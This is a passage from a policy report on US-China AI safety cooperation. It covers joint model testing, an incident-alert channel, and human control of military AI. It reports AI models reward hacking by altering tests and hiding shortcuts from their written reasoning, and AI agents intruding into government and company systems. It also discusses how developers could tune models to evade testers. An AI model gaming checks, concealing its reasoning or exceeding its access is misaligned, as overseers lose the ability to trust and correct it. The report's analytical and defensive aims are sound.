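| Languages | Ten, including Mandarin and Cantonese | Nine, including Mandarin | Not compared |
| Material | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks in each language | 119 tasks from two public sets |
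| Disagreement found | AI judge and humans differed on up to 18.9% of answers in a language | AI judges and humans differed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on judge and language | About half the tasks in the easier set gave mixed results over ten attempts |

In the second exercise, the testers checked whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. Safeguards were usually a little weaker than in English, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) was weakest. The AI judge disagreed with human markers on 10.6 percent of answers in Mandarin, and most often in Japanese.

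When the judge and the human marker disagreed, it was usually because a model had given a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. One model, asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

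Local law also affected the results. Canadian testers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* did not test for a copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired. American and Chinese testers would face many such cases, especially with political content. They should begin with tasks that are illegal in both countries, such as stealing from a bank.

Marking was harder in the third exercise, where the models acted as agents that could read files, send messages and move money in a simulation. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human markers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges counted it as a pass. The human testers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

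The AI judges were generally more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Seah and colleagues do not establish why. Chinese testers could help find the reason. Bucknall and colleagues consider multilingual testing an area where global cooperation would be especially useful.

For the hacking tests, teams from Britain, the European Union and Australia changed one setting at a time. They used two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench and the easier Intercode. The choice of task set affected the success rate most. Taking away individual tools or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's.

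Doubling the token limit hardly improved one model's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had reached the limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts. It was apparently using its tokens on approaches that did not work.

Repeated attempts mattered more, because one model solved 57 percent of the Intercode tasks on only some of its attempts, and the other model 49 percent. On these tasks, the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on luck. The statistical uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that five may be enough for a comparison like this one.

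The exercises have limits. The language results came from single runs, and with 156 tasks in each language, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. The participants were also friendly governments that did not suspect one another of stealing methods or inserting backdoors.

The United States and China could still copy much of the design. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but in slightly different computing environments, to see whether the results changed. The two rivals could do the same without entering each other's laboratories. The teams that tested hacking also used a version of Cybench that CAISI had published, although the United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise. Chinese testers could inspect the code and then use the same software.

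The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes a follow-up exercise on how agents handle sensitive data in routine work. It reports that both sides learned about running a test together as well as about testing itself. Practice in running tests together may be the main benefit of a first US-China round, regardless of how the models score.

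### A hypothetical comparison of two scores

Suppose an American and a Chinese team test the same open-weight model for hacking ability. Each team draws 200 tasks at random from one large public pool and runs the test in its own laboratory, much as American and Soviet scientists measured the same explosion with their own instruments in 1988. The model completes 62 tasks (31 percent) in the American test and 84 (42 percent) in the Chinese test.

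The gap is 11 percentage points, but each team happened to draw different tasks, so some of it may be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one pair of draws to another, is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, which is about 9 points. It therefore runs from roughly 2 to 20 points.

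The interval excludes zero. If the teams' methods were equivalent, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about once in 45 such comparisons. The testers should therefore look for a difference in their protocols, though they don't yet know whether it accounts for 2 points or 20.

They would start with the reporting forms. Perhaps the Chinese team allowed two attempts per task and the American team only one. The teams may also have treated broken tasks differently. If 30 of the American team's tasks crashed and it counted them as failures, leaving them out would raise its score to 62 out of 170, or about 36 percent, which alone would halve the gap.

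If the forms show no difference, each team could mark 50 of the other's attempts without seeing the original marks. This would show whether one team has a more lenient judge, and it takes less work than repeating the test. The teams would need to run the model again only after this check, using the same tasks and changing one setting at a time. Using the same tasks keeps chance differences in task selection from affecting the comparison. If the teams drew their tasks separately, each would need about 700 to narrow the uncertainty to 5 points either way.

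The higher score may be the more accurate one. If the Chinese team drew out an ability that the American team missed, the Americans have been underestimating the model, and perhaps other models too. They would want to know how the Chinese team did it, but the Chinese side might prefer to keep its elicitation method secret. The security reviewers could let the Chinese team name the type of difference, such as better tools or longer runs, without giving the exact instructions. The Americans could then look for the improvement themselves.

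### A training mistake that is cheap to share

Google published a good example of a mitigation lesson in October 2026. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, argues that this reasoning should be informative on tasks that the model can't complete correctly without it.

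Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for good results on many tasks. Some models learn to earn the reward by taking shortcuts, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the test so that the faulty program passes. The obvious response is to penalise shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning.

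Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

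A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the total grew by the same 26 percent, it would take 126 at the end and not mention about 46. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. The model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence is limited, since it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the features of the solutions are only an indirect sign of shortcuts. The practical advice is to keep the reasoning hidden from whatever system grades the model during training. Google does not penalise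 what its models write in their reasoning.

This lesson does well on all four criteria that Bucknall and colleagues propose. It contains no information about weapons or infrastructure and gives nobody access to a model. It is unlikely to make a model more capable, and Google has already published it. Developers in both countries could make the same mistake without noticing, because its first visible effect looks like success.

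American testers can download Chinese open-weight models and read their reasoning, so they would also benefit if Chinese developers followed the advice. If training has taught a model to leave out the shortcuts it takes, its reasoning is a poor guide to its behaviour.

A session could add to the published account. The Americans could ask whether any Chinese laboratory has compared a model's reasoning with its actions over the course of training, and what it found. The Chinese team could ask how Google discovered the error. Each side could then describe one mistake it has made and since corrected. Companies are more likely to agree if their government's delegates can describe the mistake without naming the company.

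### Whether safety methods help a rival too much

Critics of such exchanges can point out that safety research often also makes models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers people prefer. The technique made models safer and improved their performance. A developer who wants a more dangerous model can also use test scores to measure progress. And a safety method can make a model fit for release sooner, which matters if the two countries are competing for customers or military advantage.

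The objection is persuasive only for some methods, so the delegations should apply it to each item separately. A reporting form will not make any model more capable, but a new way of training models to follow instructions might, and officials would have to weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, as Sheehan suggests. They should also ask whether the rival could find the method in a published paper, in which case withholding it achieves little.

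Some safety measures are also less useful when only one country adopts them. Google argues for wide adoption on the grounds that the social value of certain mitigations falls significantly if developers do not apply them broadly to dangerous models. Chan proposes common release guidelines for the same reason.

The United States made a similar judgement about nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation, with the Soviet Union. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries benefited if neither had an accident. Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the systems they protect, so the precedent is a stronger argument for sharing simple measures than complex ones.

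Another worry is that an exchange would teach developers to evade tests. A developer that knows how foreign testers work could prepare its model to pass, and a government could use the result to give false reassurance. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly, so that a developer who knows the method still doesn't know the questions. But a developer that knows testers always stop after ten attempts could still build a model whose dangerous ability appears only after that, so testers should also vary some settings without notice.

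The Google case could be misused in the same way. Companies now know that penalising a model's written reasoning helps the model look well behaved. But testers know this too, and can check whether a model's actions match what it writes. Keeping the finding out of the dialogue would protect nobody, since it is already public.

The worry that sharing methods will help a rival is most serious for hacking and much weaker for loss of control. If American experts helped Chinese testers check whether an AI agent stops when a person tells it to, China would gain little it could use against the United States, and both countries would be safer if the check worked.

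## Warning each other of AI incidents

The United States and China can exchange testing methods at their next meeting, but they need a faster way to warn each other of incidents. If an AI agent from one country gets into the other's hospital computers, the second country's officials need to know within hours what it is and whether anyone sent it. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. They have published very little about how it would work, so most of the design is still open.

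### What is publicly known about the channel

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to He Lifeng's team in New York on 20 September. The proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, as quoted by Lonergan. Beijing had not said by the next morning whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the Chinese summit text endorsed a channel within the week. By November, Bessent was describing a quick way for either government to tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models.

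The public record has little beyond that statement of purpose. EconoTimes noted on 17 November that nobody had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It is also unclear how senior the contacts would be. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier negotiated the channel, but it could connect them, their deputies or two duty officers. Nor is it obvious which American office should be the contact, because responsibility for AI is divided among many agencies, as Asia Society points out.

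Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a Chinese commentary, collects examples of reportable events from American press reports, including destruction by an out-of-control AI system, technology leaks and attacks on key facilities. It asks whether each government would decide for itself which events are serious enough to report, or whether they would decide together. If one side alone wrote the definition, it argues, the line would serve less as a means of communication than as a way for that side to put pressure on the other.

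Sources conflict on whether the channel is already running. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was, according to the programme text published on 5 October (Chen 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*). But Huxiu reported that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had called the hotline a concept. Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, according to an Axios report of 3 October (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

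The channel was most likely not running in mid-November. Bessent, who unlike Rudd had negotiated it, treated it as unfinished in all his later statements, and neither government had announced its opening by 5 December. Rudd may have heard that officials had exchanged contact details, which would let them call each other even without an agreement on when to do so.

Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow are a useful model, but that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an AI incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit,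 puts more weight on getting the two governments into the habit of talking before a crisis. Shared criteria and regular talks depend on each other, because officials learn what a rival considers serious by discussing real events, and they need at least a rough list of such events to start.

### A Chinese ship and an American chatbot

In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's mistake. According to Huxiu, whose account follows CNN's, it happened in the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. An intelligence analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to process information about a ship in the Middle East. The resulting report said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board it. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the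 report and found it unreliable, and commanders called off the operation.

CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. The title overstates the known facts. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute, but the fatal collision near Hainan in 2001 caused one too and did not lead to war. Huxiu also suggests that the story prompted the agreement on a channel, because the talks in New York began two days after it appeared. Reuters had reported in July that those talks would take place in September, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

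The American military knew about the error in the spring. China's government seems to have learned of it from the press months later, since its foreign ministry spokesperson reported being unaware of it. The safeguard that worked was a person who checked the evidence. Earlier contact with China would not have stopped the operation, because the officers believed the report and would not have warned a rival before a surprise search. If they had asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, they probably would not have trusted the answer.

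A channel would have been valuable if the troops had boarded and found ordinary cargo. Beijing would have seen American commandos on a Chinese ship and had to guess whether a blockade was beginning. Washington could have told Beijing within the hour that the boarding was a mistake, that the troops were leaving and that no other ship was a target. Chinese officials would still have been angry. They might also have dismissed the chatbot as an excuse, with some reason, because people had ordered the raid. But they could have confirmed part of the message by watching the troops leave.

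The message would have needed to come from the military, since a Treasury official is unlikely to know about a special operations raid. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels to military AI problems in the physical world and keep other incidents in a separate dialogue. But the defence channels are slow. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. Until the two militaries have something faster, a civilian AI office that is open all night should be able to pass on an urgent military message.

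### An OpenAI model in an Australian government system

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service while taking part in an internal exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Chinese television account in Chen says the model did obtain internal files. The two accounts are compatible, since those files may not have included patient records.

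OpenAI noticed the intrusion only in August, when it reviewed the exercise, according to Chen. That was at least a month after the intrusion. The company then took between ten days and about six weeks to tell the victim, emailing the Australian authorities on 10 September. It apologised publicly on 28 September. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called such events unacceptable.

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, no channel could have carried a warning in June or July, because nobody in the United States had one to send; from August onwards, a firm deadline could have saved several weeks.

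In the meantime, Chinese defenders might well have found the intruder themselves and traced it to American servers. Their obvious suspect would have been an American intelligence agency. There was similar uncertainty in July, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it, according to press reports quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, said people would have considered the break-in cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese.

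The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. If a Chinese duty officer could ask "Is this yours?", the American side would have a reason to search its companies' records. The answer might take a day, but the search could uncover an accident that the company responsible had missed.

Bessent's account of another incident suggests that the recipient of leaked data may learn of the leak before the country the data came from. According to Brown, Bessent said in an interview on *The Axios Show* that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that the episode had helped persuade Beijing of the technology's power. A rule that each government reports only on its own models would not require the Americans to warn the Chinese about such a leak.

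### Deciding which events to report

The two sides could begin with four classes of incident:

- An AI system acts outside its operator's control and affects the other country.
- Criminals or terrorists use AI in an attack that is under way and could reach both countries.
- Someone steals a dangerous model that its developer had kept private.
- An AI failure could look like an attack, for example when a faulty system shuts down part of a power grid near a military base.

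Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the dialogue around the International AI Safety Report's categories. Of these, misuse and malfunction suit an incident channel, but systemic risks develop too slowly to need one. Elmgren and Koh exclude slow problems for the same reason. They would also exclude attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other, because a channel for shared risks would not survive if the governments used it to accuse each other.

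Some incidents will begin outside both countries. In a scenario published by Lawfare, China learns that an advanced model in a third country has begun to gather money on stock markets and probe critical infrastructure. Chinese officials have minutes to warn the Americans. Either government should be able to send such a warning without first establishing whose model it is.

Setting the threshold is harder than listing the classes. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised or misused, or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. This definition suits emergencies, but it would exclude the Australian intrusion, which endangered nobody. It would probably also exclude the ship case, because the Americans cancelled the raid before anyone was in danger. Yet a government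 would want to hear about an intrusion like the Australian one, because it could mistake the intrusion for spying.

A better threshold would be based on how an incident could look to the other government. A government would send a message if an incident has reached the other country, may soon reach it, or could reasonably lead the other side to suspect an attack. Officials would still have to use their judgement, as they did under the US-Soviet agreement of 1971. The two governments could leave less open to dispute by adding a few automatic triggers, such as any uncontrolled AI agent in the systems of a hospital, bank or power company in the other country.

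Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers for using the channel. One version, with deadlines that the working group could adjust after practice, might look like this:

| Tier | When to use it | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alert | Harm is under way or close, or the event could pass for an attack | An agent is switching off pumps at a foreign water company | Two hours after the government learns of it |
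| Notice | The event reached the other country but is now under control | A model copied files from a foreign ministry before its developer stopped it | 72 hours |
| Routine exchange | A near miss, or a lesson with no effect abroad | An analyst trusted a chatbot's report without checking it | Next working-group meeting |

The ship case would fit in the bottom tier. Few governments would admit that they had nearly boarded a rival's ship, and admitting it could reveal how they track shipping. But American officials could describe the analyst's mistake and the check they introduced afterwards without mentioning the ship.

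The channel could have deadlines without punishing either side for missing them. A side that missed one would have to explain why at the next meeting. In October, Yuyuan Tantian proposed consequences for failing to report, but Washington is unlikely to accept them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Elmgren and Koh also want the channel to be voluntary.

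### How many alerts to send

Most strange behaviour by AI systems is harmless. Huxiu reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI acting outside human control in 2026 as of 9 August, and that most had done no real damage. If a duty officer called Beijing about each one, officials there would soon stop paying attention. Each government therefore needs a filter, meaning rules and staff for deciding which reports to pass on.

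Suppose one country has 1,000 anomalies a year, of which 5 are serious. Its officials are choosing between two filters.

| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events it flags | 80% of 5 = 4 | 60% of 5 = 3 |
| Harmless events it flags | 2% of 995, or about 20 | 0.2% of 995, or about 2 |
| Alerts sent in a year | About 24 | About 5 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 6 | 3 in 5 |
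| Serious events missed | 1 | 2 |

Most of the loose filter's alerts are false alarms, even though it flags only 2 percent of harmless events, because harmless events far outnumber serious ones. Switching to the strict filter removes about 18 false alarms a year but misses one more serious event. On those figures alone, the loose filter is the better choice if missing a serious event does more harm than about 18 false alarms. A false alarm may take up a few hours and cause some embarrassment, while an unexplained attack on a power grid could do much more harm.

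That comparison assumes the recipient treats every alert with equal care. Officials who have found five of the last six alerts false will probably respond more slowly to the next one. If they act promptly on fewer than three-quarters of the alerts from the loose filter, fewer than three of its four real warnings will have any effect. The strict filter would then do more good, provided officials acted promptly on all its alerts.

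The governments can get most of the benefit of both filters by using two tiers. Events that the strict filter catches would trigger urgent alerts, and those that only the loose filter catches would go out as ordinary notices. If the loose filter catches everything the strict one does, the recipient would get about five urgent alerts a year, three of them real, and about 19 notices that it could read in office hours. The recipient would still have to read the notices, because one of them would concern a serious event.

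A year of real incidents would not show which filter a country has. If five serious events occur in a year and the strict filter has an independent 60 percent chance of catching each, it has about a one in three chance of catching at least four. Officials can measure a filter much better by testing it on invented cases whose seriousness they already know.

### Writing and sending the first message

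The first message should answer four questions: what happened, whether anyone intended it, what the sender is doing about it and what it does not yet know. Imagine that an American company's agent gets into the computers of a hospital group in Chengdu. Two hours after learning of this, the American duty officer might report the following:

1. An AI agent run by an American company entered the hospitals' appointment system at 02:10. Some appointments may be lost.
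2. The company says this was an accident. The officer has found no sign that any American agency directed it, and is still checking.
3. The company is shutting the agent down and expects all its activity to stop by 05:00.
4. Nobody knows yet whether the agent copied patient records or whether other copies are running. The next message will follow by 08:00.

The message omits how the agent got in, because others could copy the method. The hospitals' security staff will need that information, but it can go to them separately. The promise that the activity will stop by 05:00 may be the most useful item, because Chinese technicians can check whether it does.

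The statement about intention needs the most care. A duty officer cannot honestly write that no American agency was involved without asking the agencies, and an intelligence service may not reply overnight. Writing that the government "has found no sign" of American involvement is a weaker claim, but the officer can defend it later. Both governments should also accept that a first message may be wrong. If officials fear punishment for an error, they will wait until they are certain and miss the deadline.

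A standard form would save time and reduce translation errors. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two sides draw on existing schemes for recording AI incidents, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Text is safer than speech for the first contact, as it was on the 1963 hotline, and AI's ability to imitate an official's voice is now another reason to use it.

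The offices need to authenticate alerts because a forged one could do damage. A criminal who convinced Chinese officials that an attack was an American accident might delay their defence by hours. Each office should therefore use encrypted equipment and codes that officials exchange in person, number every message and confirm urgent alerts on a second line. The receiving office should ask only whether the other sent message 14, for example, so that a duty officer can reply without political approval.

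The office that receives an alert should also have to acknowledge it within 30 minutes, pass it to technical staff and send back any urgent questions. It would not have to accept the sender's explanation or promise restraint. Judging by their past behaviour, Chinese leaders may take much longer to give a political reply, so the office should let a duty officer send the acknowledgement.

Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies. The State Department could lead on the American side with technical help from CAISI, and the foreign ministry could lead on the Chinese side with help from the Cyberspace Administration. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link with Moscow, so it has staff who know how to handle such messages. This arrangement would also keep the channel separate from the tariff talks, where a negotiator might be tempted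 to delay an answer. A diplomat may not understand a technical report, though, so a CAISI specialist would have to be on call every night.

### Following up and practising

Within about 30 days of an urgent alert, the sender should provide a short written account of the cause, the damage and the repair. If the alert was false, the sender should say so and explain what misled it. Godek and Elmgren include consultation after an incident among the four functions of their proposed dialogue. Twice a year, the working group could compare both countries' lists of alerts and ask each country which alerts from the other were useful and which other events it would have liked to hear about.

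Regular use keeps a line working between crises. The two offices could exchange a test message every day and a practice alert every month. Twice a year they could run an unannounced drill with an invented incident, marking every message clearly as an exercise. A good drill would introduce new information halfway through, such as the discovery of a second runaway agent, because the first messages in a real incident are often incomplete.

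Drills would show how long each office took to acknowledge the message, whether the right specialist was available, and which words the translators disputed. They couldn't establish whether a frightened leader would believe an alert, but they would at least remove simpler causes of failure, such as a wrong number or an expired code.

### How the channel could fail

A government may keep quiet about an incident it knows of because it is embarrassed, wants to protect an investigation, or has fallen out with the other side, as Beijing had when it left American calls unanswered after earlier crises. A channel can also make silence more dangerous, because if Chinese officials expect a call after every American accident, they may take the absence of one as proof of an attack. Yet a government may be silent because it does not know about the incident. In the Australian case, OpenAI itself did not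 know what its model had done for at least a month. The two governments should therefore state in writing that a missing alert is not evidence of intent, and that the side that expected it should ask what happened.

False reassurance is harder to prevent, because a government could describe its own cyberattack as an accident. A promise that the activity will stop at a given time helps only a little. If the activity does stop then, this shows that the sender can reach the system, but an attacker could also stop on schedule. The recipient should therefore keep defending its computers whatever the message says, and the two governments should agree in the channel's rules that doing so is not an insult. The sender also has a reason not to lie, because after one exposed lie the recipient would have little trust in its honest alerts.

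Honest errors may be more common than lies. A company under pressure may tell its government that an incident is under control before it has checked. If each message separates what the government has verified from what the company has told it, the recipient can decide how much to rely on each.

Either side could also use an alert for propaganda. Chen records that the Chinese programme that reported the Australian intrusion then cited analysts who see light American regulation of AI as a way to protect technological dominance. American officials have used tests of Chinese models to warn foreign customers against them, and could use a Chinese alert the same way. The governments could agree to keep alerts confidential for 30 days, unless the public needs a warning. They could also agree not to cite alerts as grounds for sanctions. Both promises would be hard to enforce, especially if a member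 of Congress obtained a copy of an alert. The best protection may be to send only facts that the company will have to disclose anyway.

A warning is most likely to fail before either government is involved, because AI companies usually learn of an incident first and have customers, investors and lawyers to think about. The US government's reviews of American models are voluntary, and Bessent told Axios that people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility, Brown reported. According to Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, a new federal task force has 120 days to advise on AI, reportedly including how incidents should be reported within the United States. It is not due to finish until early 2027. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but Elmgren and Koh consider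 domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries.

They would still open the channel now, since building one takes time and the risks are growing quickly. That is reasonable as long as each government also works on learning about incidents from its own developers. American officials could ask developers to report, within 24 hours of discovery, any uncontrolled system that reaches an outside network, and promise not to use a report made on time as the sole basis for a penalty. Officials should also ask developers to check their agents' activity during training and testing every few days, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company little reason to look.

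Open-weight models would remain a gap even then. Their developers often cannot see who is running them, so a Chinese company might not know that its model was attacking a bank from a rented server in a third country. The bank, or the firm that owns the server, would be more likely to notice. Both governments would therefore need to collect reports from companies like these as well as from AI developers.

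## Declaring human control of weapons, and checking what is claimed

The United States and China have jointly declared only one restraint on AI, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed it in Lima in November 2024. After the Shenzhen summit two years later, Bessent described a broader understanding about major military operations, which Beijing has not confirmed. Outsiders cannot verify either one, because no government will let a rival examine its command systems. Claims about commercial AI models are easier to check, but American testers can check far more of them than Chinese testers.

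### The Lima statement

The United States committed to human control of nuclear weapons before it asked China to do so. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks in Geneva twelve days later.

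In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published that statement and added that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. The timing is consistent with this, but neither government's summary of the talks mentions military AI, and Dean's appeal shows that the United States was also publicly pressing for the pledge. The talks may have helped without being the main cause.

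The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a president makes that decision, sensors have to detect a launch, computers have to interpret the signals and advisers have to present the options. The American policy of 2022 also covers "informing" the decision and carrying it out. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a nuclear strike in response ten minutes later, the Lima statement's requirement would still be met, because a human made the decision.

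This has nearly happened with simpler computers. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. An officer trained to trust a more persuasive system might have passed the warning on.

The Lima statement also leaves out AI advice to commanders, which both countries have reasons to use. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. His position is consistent with the statement, which allows a machine to rank a president's options as long as the president chooses one. The statement would also allow AI to select targets for conventional forces, even though a conventional strike on missile bases or command posts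 could start a nuclear war.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after the summit, Bessent gave CNBC two versions of what the presidents had agreed on military AI, both quoted by AsiaOne. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the second, no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The phrase "any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the second version might cover only the order that starts a campaign.

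Both versions also refer to human involvement, which is weaker than the human control in the Lima statement because it doesn't require that a person be able to refuse. Someone who is involved may only be watching, or may approve 500 targets in a minute without looking at any of them.

| Function | Lima, in both governments' accounts | Shenzhen, in Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human involvement, as in any major action |
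| Warning of a nuclear attack | Not covered | Unclear |
| Advice to commanders | Not covered | Unclear |
| Conventional forces | General promise of prudence | Human involvement, at least in major operations |

Trump described the discussion in vaguer terms. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Despite the headline, this was a shared opinion, and neither leader promised to create any guardrails. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, is more careful, reporting only that the leaders agreed guardrails were good. According to BigGo Finance, Trump also said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

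The Chinese account, reproduced by Xiong, does not mention guardrails or military decisions. It records Xi's call for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but presents this as his own view. The same text says "the two sides" agreed on the action plan for the wider relationship. Beijing could have recorded a military agreement that way, as it did after Lima.

Xi had already used the phrase at the White House in September, when Trump was resisting curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). It is therefore weak evidence of a new agreement in Shenzhen.

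Bessent was probably describing a real conversation, since he was in China with the president and the idea suits both governments. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade and energy, so the presidents had little time to define anything. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Officials preparing the next session should treat Bessent's statement as an American report of a shared view and ask their Chinese counterparts to confirm a text.

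### Whether unverifiable declarations are worth making

Supporters can point out that such declarations give officials a standard to cite. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated system to respond to a nuclear attack if its leaders had too little time to do so. An official who opposed a similar proposal today could quote a president's public promise. A Chinese officer could do the same, and would have added protection because the promise was Xi's.

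A declaration like Lima's also requires little of either country, because neither has to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. It serves both leaders' interests, since each would be safer if the other's machines could not start a war by mistake. Bessent made a version of this argument on CNBC when he said the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

Critics reply that promising to do what a country already does changes nothing. The two countries have exchanged this kind of promise before. In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that they would not aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had complied, and crews could re-aim the missiles within minutes. The promise may have made an accidental launch slightly less dangerous, but it placed no real limit on a deliberate one.

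Some declarations are also misleading. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, but Warsaw Pact documents found in East Germany after the Cold War contained plans to use them early in a European war. On 3 January 2022, the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Vladimir Putin, repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

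A declaration on AI could also mislead the public at home. Someone who reads that humans control nuclear weapons may assume that AI plays no part, even though both militaries would still be free to use it for warning and advice. Legislators might then stop asking about those uses.

The dispute depends largely on whether insiders could recognise a breach. An automatic launch system would plainly violate the Lima statement, so the officers who built it would know they were breaking their president's word. The statement is therefore worth keeping even though it can't be verified. Bessent's second version rules out very little, since major operations already begin with an order from a person. The Shenzhen understanding will have little value until both governments write down what a human has to do.

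### Extending the statement

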